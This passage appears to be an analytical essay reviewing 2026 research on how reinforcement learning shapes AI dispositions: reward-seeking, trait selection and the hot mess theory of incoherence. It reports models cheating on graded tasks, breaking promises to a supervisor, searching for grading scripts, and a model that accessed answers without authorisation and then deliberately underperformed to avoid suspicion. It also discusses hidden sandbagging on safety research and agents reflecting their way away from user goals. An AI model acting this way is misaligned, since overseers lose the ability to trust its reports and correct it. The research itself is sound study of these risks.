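Other training produces a disposition that appears only in one kind of situation. In August 2026, Anthropic trained a version of its Claude model on the worst reinforcement learning tasks it could find, many of which invited cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, this "Hacker Opus" cheated often on graded tasks, but on tasks without hacking, tests or grading it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would comply with such requests if Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. This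 looks more like a drive that certain contexts activate than a general change of goals. Anyone who argues that general solutions always win would have to explain why this one did not extend beyond graded tasks.

### Pleasing the grader

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's attempts in reinforcement learning. Whenever the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one that tries to do what its developers intend. To tell these dispositions apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what models believe about the grader and measures how their behaviour changes.

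They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that described what the grader rewards. They didn't put this information in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested. The documents never described how AI models behave, because a model might simply have copied that behaviour.

A change in one belief isn't enough. Suppose a model reads that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and starts to use them. It may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. Their measure is

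grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't).

If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with neither party has a gap of about zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. In a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests, the grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. A blog version, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, adds that the gap changed far less in a second model that had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

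#### What changed during training

The main experiment used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another, so greater responsiveness to authority in general does not fully explain the growth.

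The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish its task without the tool. These are the rates at which it broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
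| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The gaps are more informative than the separate rates because, at the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its earlier level. Reading so much about honesty probably made the model more honest overall.

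Of the evidence about language models, this comes closest to circuit competition between goals. Within one training run, a disposition to satisfy the grader gained influence over behaviour relative to a disposition to follow the developers. The disposition to satisfy the grader also comes close to meeting the definition of a goal, because the models pursued the grader's approval in different ways. Some searched for the script that graded them, and one added irrelevant code because a hidden script checked for it. The researchers chose these examples for their clarity.

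However, the gap could also grow because the later checkpoint is better at applying what it read in the documents, even if the early model favoured the grader just as strongly. The stable gaps between other parties don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it remembered the documents. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. For example, a model might attend to graders in coding tasks and ignore them in ordinary conversation.

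The result may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, which could explain the difference. Still, we can't assume that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward.

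### A rule for which traits spread

Biologists use the Price equation to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, where the "population" is the set of attempts that a model might make at a task. Suppose that each attempt either has a trait, such as mentioning the grader, or lacks it. Let T be 1 for attempts with the trait and 0 for the others, and let w be an attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

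change in the share of attempts with the trait = Cov(w, T).

The covariance is positive if the update tends to make attempts with the trait more likely. This formula is true of any update, so it predicts nothing until we add a rule for w. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, w = 1 + η × (reward − average reward), where η sets the size of the update. The change is then

η × p × (1 − p) × (r_with − r_without),

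where p is the share of attempts with the trait, and the two r terms are the average rewards with and without it. This is the same expression that described the shift between strategies A and B. If 20% of attempts have the trait, their average reward is 0.6 and that of the others is 0.5, then an update with η = 1 raises the share to 21.6%.

A trait can spread during training without helping to earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking* describes a small simulation in which a trait had no effect on the reward but was more common among high-quality actions. The trait spread, and it declined when it was instead more common among low-quality actions. A disposition could likewise spread in a language model because it tends to accompany competent work.

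Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it in several reinforcement learning set-ups.

#### Why variety favours general strategies

*Physics of RL*, a forum post, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment through either a habit that works only there or a general strategy, such as finding out what the grader checks. Both earn the same reward. Each habit's logit starts 5 higher than the general strategy's, so the model initially uses the general strategy less than 1% of the time. Training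 consists of 10,000 attempts, divided equally among the environments. The logit of a habit or the general strategy rises by 1 for every 1,000 attempts in which it could be useful.

| Number of environments | Logit gain for the general strategy | Logit gain for each habit | Final share of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 98% |

The general strategy gains from every attempt, while each habit gains only from attempts in its own environment. The calculation doesn't account for rarely used strategies getting less reinforcement. It also assumes that what the model learns about the general strategy in one environment carries over fully to the others. With no carry-over, the general strategy would gain no more than each habit and would stay at 0.7%.

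In the forum post's different toy model, more varied training can also make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start. A commenter on *Physics of RL* stressed the condition about carry-over and added that some motivations might win because they improve faster. For example, a model that reasons explicitly about reward might do badly at first but discover effective strategies sooner.

### Trait selection and circuit efficiency

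The efficiency theory and the trait rule both imply that variety favours general solutions, but for different reasons. In modular addition, memorising more examples requires larger weights. In reinforcement learning, more variety means that each narrow habit gets a smaller share of the training.

The rules also apply at different times. Efficiency selects between circuits that already give equally good answers, whereas under the trait rule, reward stops selecting between two traits once they earn the same amount, because r_with − r_without is then zero. A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers earn the same reward as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the trait rule by itself doesn't explain why the o3 checkpoints moved towards the grader. Some graders in the run may have been flawed, so that attempts aimed at the grader scored higher. Or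 the rewards may have stayed equal, and something like efficiency favoured following the grader. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers could test the first by repeating the run with more accurate graders.

The starting point matters more under the trait rule than under the efficiency theory, because a trait that never appears can't spread and a rare one spreads slowly. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer process, so a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning are important. Under the efficiency theory, the more efficient circuit should win from any starting point, although experiments on modular addition found that the starting point had some effect.

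A trait is also a feature of behaviour, and many different circuits could produce it. Some alignment researchers try to connect behaviour to mechanisms using the term "cognitive patterns". *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition of these as computations within an AI that influence its actions and can gain or lose influence through selection. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a competition between motivations, in which training strengthens the motivation behind a highly rewarded behaviour at the expense of others that the model might have acted on in that context.

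This is circuit competition applied to goals, but nobody can observe the motivations directly, and several could produce the same rewarded behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks. For example, a model might care about its score on the current task, or about whether training will preserve its current behaviour. If both motivations lead to the same actions in training, they earn the same reward, so the trait rule can't predict which one the model will have.

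### Conflicting drives or one consistent objection

A model can also do worse work than it is capable of without telling its developers. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. The model stated this motive in its written reasoning. Similar behaviour would be harder to interpret without such reasoning.

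Suppose a developer gives a model matched coding tasks, framed as either safety research or AI capabilities research. The model completes 20% of the graded items under the capabilities framing but only 10% under the safety framing, and its responses don't disclose that it held back. The gap grows during reinforcement learning.

The model might seem to have two conflicting drives, one to complete the task and one to avoid contributing to the research. It attempts the work but doesn't do it properly, as we might expect if both drives influenced each attempt. The gap would then grow during reinforcement learning because the relative strength of the drives changes.

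The same results could come from one consistent ethical objection. A model might reasonably object to some safety research, such as deliberately training another model to cheat, as Anthropic did with Hacker Opus. A locksmith who fits a lock well for a homeowner but badly for a suspected burglar has one set of values. Likewise, a model could respond to the purpose of a task without any conflict between its values.

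Secret underperformance wouldn't show whether a model has competing influences or a single goal. A model with a sincere objection could refuse openly, so some other influence might have discouraged refusal. But a model with a single goal might also hide its objection if it expected developers to retrain it for refusing.

A model's average score on safety tasks would not show whether it had an ethical objection to them or conflicting drives. If the model did nothing useful on half of the tasks and worked normally on the rest, its score would fall from 20% to 10%, but it could also fall to 10% if the model put less effort into every task. An ethical objection should produce the first pattern, with the model failing mostly on the most objectionable tasks and failing on the same ones when researchers repeat them. Conflicting drives would more naturally produce partial effort on many tasks, or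 different choices on repeated attempts at the same task. If the model also did worst on the tasks about which it expressed ethical doubts, an objection would be the better explanation. Both explanations could still apply, since a model might object consistently and also have a separate drive to appear cooperative.

Growth in the gap would be similarly ambiguous. Reinforcement learning might have made the model more reluctant, perhaps along with making it reason more carefully about tasks. It might also have improved the model's work more under the capabilities framing than under the safety framing, which would widen the gap without increasing the model's reluctance.

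### What a supporter of the toy analogy could have predicted

Someone who believed in 2022 that goals compete the way circuits do could have predicted one of these results fairly confidently. If a general disposition is more efficient than a narrow one, changing the learning schedule should not change which one wins, and Zhang and colleagues found that it didn't. But that prediction depends on the general disposition being more efficient, which researchers established only after emergent misalignment had surprised them. A supporter could just as well have expected the narrow disposition to win, because a rule about code seems simpler than a change of character.

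The rise of reward-seeking in o3 is partial support for the analogy with toy circuits. Someone who accepted the analogy could have predicted that long training on varied tasks would strengthen some general strategy, but not which one, because "do what the user wants" is about as general as "do what the grader rewards". The reasons to expect the second strategy depend on facts about reinforcement learning, such as flaws in its scoring, that have no counterpart in modular addition.

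The analogy gives no reason to expect that answer length would affect how quickly a model recovers, or that Hacker Opus would cheat only on graded tasks. The null result in Olmo 3 could fit the analogy if the model had too little training, but the analogy included no prior estimate of how much would be enough.

One problem with the analogy is that it doesn't specify what competes. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) examines "circuit Darwinism", the view that circuits are units of selection, and finds that the view's predictions vary widely with how one defines a circuit. To test the analogy fairly, a supporter would have to name the rival dispositions before a training run, say how to measure each, and predict which the data and graders will favour.

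## Incoherent behaviour that needs no conflict of goals

An agent with a single goal can still behave inconsistently. It may make mistakes, lose its place in a long task or change its mind about what the goal requires. The fourth premise, that the outcome of circuit competition determines how coherent an agent's goals are, does not account for these causes. If they explain most incoherent behaviour, knowing which circuits won would tell us little about how steadily an agent pursues a goal.

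### The hot mess theory

In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned whether greater intelligence brings greater coherence, a common assumption behind the fear that a superintelligent AI would relentlessly pursue one wrong goal. He pointed out that people constantly undermine their own plans, even though they seem to be the most intelligent animals. His hot mess theory proposes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

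He tested the idea with a survey of 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each of three groups (living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models), entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

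Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and the coherence rankings are its weak point. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Their instructions described coherence in three ways, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. An entity can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the other. A large company, unlike a thermostat, is hard to describe with one utility function, but it may still pursue its many aims efficiently. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people may see incoherence in a clever animal's behaviour because they don't understand what it is trying to do.

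Commenters on an alignment forum added that the choice of organisations could have produced the trend among them. If organisations become well known by being either very clever or very focused, a list of well-known ones will include few that are neither, and the two qualities will seem to conflict even if they are unrelated.

They also made the more basic objection that a system can be effective, and dangerous, without a simple objective. People are incoherent by Sohl-Dickstein's standard, but they build roads and helicopters and have far more influence over their surroundings than any other animal. He had anticipated part of this objection, suggesting that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that applies 90% of them coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while a less coherent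 agent that applies only half of its 100 units coherently has an effectiveness of 50.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced the raters' judgements with measurements. They had models attempt the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0% if the model makes the same mistake every time and 100% if its mistakes cancel out.

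Suppose a model tries to fix a software bug ten times, and a single test scores each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

With one pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, as long as the model fails at least once. A model that nearly always fixes the bug is therefore more "incoherent" than one that never does. The measure describes what a model's errors are like, so showing how often they occur requires a separate number.

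In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The tests used graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, real software bugs and questions about AI safety, with at least 30 attempts at each.

#### Longer reasoning

Error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer and on software tasks where it took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, the trend with reasoning length was nearly identical across model sizes, even though larger models answered more questions correctly.

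Some safety questions were open-ended, so the researchers converted each written answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely those lists varied. Answers generally varied more when the model had reasoned for longer. In an extreme case, which they chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a multiple-choice question about being disconnected.

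A conflict between a drive to survive and a drive to accept human control could explain the switching, but a model with no strong tendency either way would also switch. The researchers did not examine the mechanisms behind the answers, so the switching is not evidence for either explanation.

#### Larger models

On easy general-knowledge questions, error-incoherence fell as Qwen3 models got larger. On the hardest ones, it stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. Bias fell with size at about the same rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones, so it made up more of the remaining error. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

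The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent in several settings. A forum critic objected that in most experiments, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. In Gemma 3, for example, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. In a blog version revised after criticism, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, which fits the results better than the abstract's emphasis does. They still argue that making models larger will not be enough to remove inconsistent errors.

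### An optimiser with only one objective

One of their experiments bears directly on the fourth premise, because it produced growing error-incoherence in networks that had only one objective to learn. The task was to find the lowest point of a quadratic function, which is shaped like a bowl:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b).

Here x is a position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point and A sets how steeply the sides rise. The bowl curved 50 times as strongly in one direction as in another, which made it long and narrow.

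A simple program moved downhill from random starting points in steps of fixed length. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long. They trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million weights to predict the program's next step from its current position, with all the numbers written out as digits. They then tested whether each transformer could move downhill by following its own predictions. Each one started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps from each, predicting every new step from the position it had just reached.

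Larger transformers followed the correct path for longer and finished closer to the lowest point. Bias and variance both shrank, but bias shrank much faster, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The final positions varied because the transformers made small prediction errors, which led to different endpoints from different starting points. A rival goal could not have caused this variation, because every path in the training data led towards the same point. Random sampling did not cause it either, since the transformers always produced their most probable output.

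Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 8, and a large one has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 2. Error-incoherence, the share of total error due to variance, rises from 50% to 80%, while total error falls from 16 to 2.5. The large model is a much better optimiser, so it is the greater concern for anyone worried about a powerful AI with the wrong objective.

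Error-incoherence also can't show whether a model has conflicting goals. If the right final position is 0, one model might go to 0 in half of its attempts and to a rival destination at 10 in the other half. Its average would be 5, so its squared bias and variance would both be 25. Another model might always aim for 0 but drift, finishing at 5 on average with a standard deviation of 5. It would have the same bias, variance and error-incoherence. A plot of the final positions would distinguish the two models, because only the first model's positions would form two clusters.

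Researchers could extend the experiment by adding some paths that lead to a second low point, with nothing in the input to indicate which low point to approach, and varying their proportion. They could then measure how much more inconsistency there is with a rival goal than with one goal alone.

The standard that applies to grokking also applies to the synthetic experiment, because its transformers are about as small as the networks that learn modular arithmetic and its task is just as artificial. It shows that a network can become more variance-dominated without a conflict of goals, but not that this is why Sonnet 4 or o4-mini gives inconsistent answers. Hägele and colleagues state that they did not explore the mechanisms behind their results.

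The researchers suggest two reasons to expect inconsistency. One is that errors accumulate over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. The other is that very few of the processes that could generate a series of actions would reliably move towards a fixed goal, so developers have to train this property into a model. The forum critic replied that very few such processes would produce grammatical English either, which language models do well. One of the researchers answered that this was the point, since developers have to work for nearly every useful property. Both are right, but the argument is then little help in predicting how coherent a model will be after that work.

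### Objections to the measure

#### Whether it measures coherence

The forum critic's main objection was that error-incoherence is not what people usually mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has almost no error, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of that error is variance. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. The critic saw no reason to think a high incoherence score meant that a powerful model would not pursue harmful goals.

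The paper's definition supports this objection because it allows a model to have less error but more error-incoherence, as in the bug-fixing example. One of the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and said that "cross-sample error consistency" would be more precise. The researchers had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. An agent could choose a different harmful plan on each attempt and carry out every one competently.

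Another of the researchers replied that the measure still matters for safety. If a model's unwanted behaviour differs from one attempt to the next, many copies of it are less likely to work towards the same harmful end. He argued that the framework also allows for a model that secretly and consistently pursues its own goal, because this would show up as bias. This is reasonable for tasks on which the model reveals its goal, but a model that behaved well throughout the tests would show little bias, whatever it might do later.

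The tasks also excluded one likely source of consistent failure. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, where the target was a correct answer or a passing test, but they expect it to dominate in more capable models when developers specify the objective badly. A model that had learned to satisfy a flawed grader, for example, might fail very consistently.

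#### Whether difficult questions explain the trend

Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning goes with more inconsistent errors. One commenter thought the result was trivial, because both people and models make more random mistakes on harder tasks. But on the science questions, bias also rose with reasoning length. Variance rose faster than bias, which the definition does not guarantee.

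Hägele and colleagues also controlled for difficulty directly. For each science question, they split the attempts into a shorter and a longer half by length of reasoning. For each software task, they split them by number of actions. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this, because both halves contain the same questions.

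A second forum critique offers an explanation that the comparison within questions cannot rule out. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning might lead to only one or two answers, while a longer chain could lead to any of four. Attempts with longer reasoning would then vary more because of how the question is built, regardless of the model.

Another experiment in the paper varied the reasoning budget, a setting that lets models reason for longer. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning by itself made errors inconsistent, larger budgets should have increased error-incoherence. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a sign that an attempt is going badly than a cause of it. This remains uncertain because the companies have not published how the budgets work, and a larger budget may change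 how a model reasons as well as for how long.

There is therefore good evidence that long reasoning correlates with inconsistent errors in these models, but the cause is still unclear. None of the proposed explanations requires rival goals, though the experiments did not test for such goals.

### Correcting mistakes

A network that learns modular addition gives its answer in a single pass, so it cannot check its work, try again or pick the most common answer from several attempts. A capable agent can do all three, and each can make its behaviour more consistent without changing its weights.

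Hägele and colleagues measured the effect of combining attempts, which they call ensembling. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, each giving probabilities for the options, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. For example, if a single attempt has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging 3 attempts lowers the variance to 0.1 and error-incoherence to 50%, and averaging 30 lowers the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence to about 9%.

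The same circuits produce all of these answers. If coherence can still change this much, the outcome of circuit competition does not determine it. Reasoning can have a similar effect. In the ladder test, it made the GPT-5.4 models' preferences more consistent. The rule for combining an agent's drives can also determine whether its preferences form a cycle, as in the voting example.

Ensembling is less useful to an agent that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo an action to try it 30 times. But it can notice that it has gone off course and turn back. Suppose an agent has to follow a straight line, and each step moves it sideways by a random amount, typically 1 centimetre. With no correction, it will typically be about 10 centimetres from the line after 100 steps and a metre away after 10,000. If it removes a tenth of its distance from the line at each step, the typical distance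 levels off at about 2.3 centimetres, however far it walks. The agent has the same goal and makes the same random errors in both cases.

It is less clear how well language models do this. Hägele and colleagues counted how often the Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" while reasoning, which may indicate that a model is reconsidering. On the science questions, they found no clear relationship between this count and error-incoherence. On general knowledge, models that wrote "Wait" more often relative to the length of their reasoning made less consistent errors, perhaps because they reconsidered answers that were already right.

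A supporter of the fourth premise could reply that error correction is a learned skill, so the circuits for it may have won a competition during training. That is plausible, and if so, circuit competition would indirectly influence coherence. But those circuits would be rival methods of doing a task, and an agent could gain or lose them without any change in its goals.

### Reflecting on goals

In his 2023 post, Sohl-Dickstein allowed that sufficiently intelligent agents might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent. He proposed treating it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, because a powerful AI that consistently pursued the wrong goal would then be more likely.

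A forum essay from 2025 describes how such reflection could begin in an agent built on a language model. To complete a long project, an agent has to divide it into subgoals and keep checking whether each one still serves its purpose. An agent that is fixing a slow web page might realise that nobody needs the page and ask its user whether to delete it. The same habit could lead it to ask why it is following the user's request at all. Although the request is marked as the main goal, the agent can ask what further purpose it serves, as it would with a subgoal.

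Ordinary training might not prevent this. Reinforcement learning discourages an agent from changing goals, because it earns no reward if it abandons its task. But the agent earns more if it thinks carefully about what the task requires, and this encourages it to reinterpret its goals. The essay argues that training would suppress goal changes only until they became rare in training, so they could return in unfamiliar situations.

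Reflection could then make the agent more coherent. Open-ended goals compete for the same time and resources, so an agent that notices this has a reason to rank them. If it has a lasting memory, it also has a reason to stop its later self from changing the ranking. The essay compares this to a liquid becoming solid. An agent that used to adopt whatever goal each user gave it might settle on priorities of its own and keep them.

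The immediate effect could also be less coherence, because an agent that revises its goals each time it thinks about them does not pursue any of them steadily. Which effect is stronger might depend on the agent's memory as much as on its weights. Two copies of one model could reach different conclusions in different conversations, and only a copy that recorded its conclusion would act on it the following week.

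A commenter objected that being able to reason about a goal doesn't mean being able to change it. People can ask whether they want to be thirsty, but they can't decide not to be. Developers have also trained language models so heavily to follow instructions that a model might be unable to reason its way out of following them. The essayist replied that hunger strikers override a basic drive to pursue a goal they adopted by reasoning. The example supports both sides, since the strikers act on the new goal but remain hungry.

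The essay reported finding no experiment that directly tested what happens when models reason about their main goals, so its argument establishes only a possible route to coherence. This route differs from circuit competition because a reflective agent could change which goal it acts on while its weights stay fixed, whereas in modular addition, gradient descent changes the weights and nothing in the network considers the alternatives.

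### Keeping to a task for longer

If errors accumulate and agents cannot correct them, we would expect models to fail at long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed time horizons doubling every four months, and the update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

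To reach longer time horizons, models must make fatal mistakes less often. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of work. With a one-hour time horizon, that chance is 50%. If the horizon doubled every four months, after a year it would be eight hours and the chance would be about 8%. A mistake that the agent notices and repairs is not fatal, so the improvement could come from fewer mistakes, better correction or both.

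This progress counts against the idea that more capable models are less able to carry through a long plan. As one commenter on the original hot mess theory argued, developers want agents that finish their work, so they select for capability and coherence together. Some forum critics thought the progress refuted the theory, but time horizons measure how often models fail, while error-incoherence describes the failures that remain. Models could complete longer tasks while their remaining failures became more random.

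We can't tell from a time horizon which kind of failure is more common. A model with an eight-hour horizon could complete half of the eight-hour tasks every time and never complete the rest, or it could complete every task on half of its attempts. Its success rate would be 50% either way, but its error-incoherence would be 0% in the first case and 50% in the second. METR could distinguish these cases by reporting how much results vary between repeated attempts at the same task.

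Progress on checkable tasks also carries over only partly to other work. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also differed greatly by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

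Weak results on open-ended work need not mean that an agent's goals are incoherent, because an agent can pursue a task steadily and still do it badly if it lacks judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Success on long tasks is good evidence that models can pursue an outcome for a long time, often by changing their methods when something fails. It does not show that an agent has one stable set of goals, because each task's instructions supply the outcome to pursue. An agent could work steadily for the equivalent of a full working day on one project, then make the opposite trade-off between speed and honesty on the next. Researchers could test for this by giving an agent several long projects that force the same trade-off, varying only details that should not matter, and checking whether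 it chooses the same way each time.
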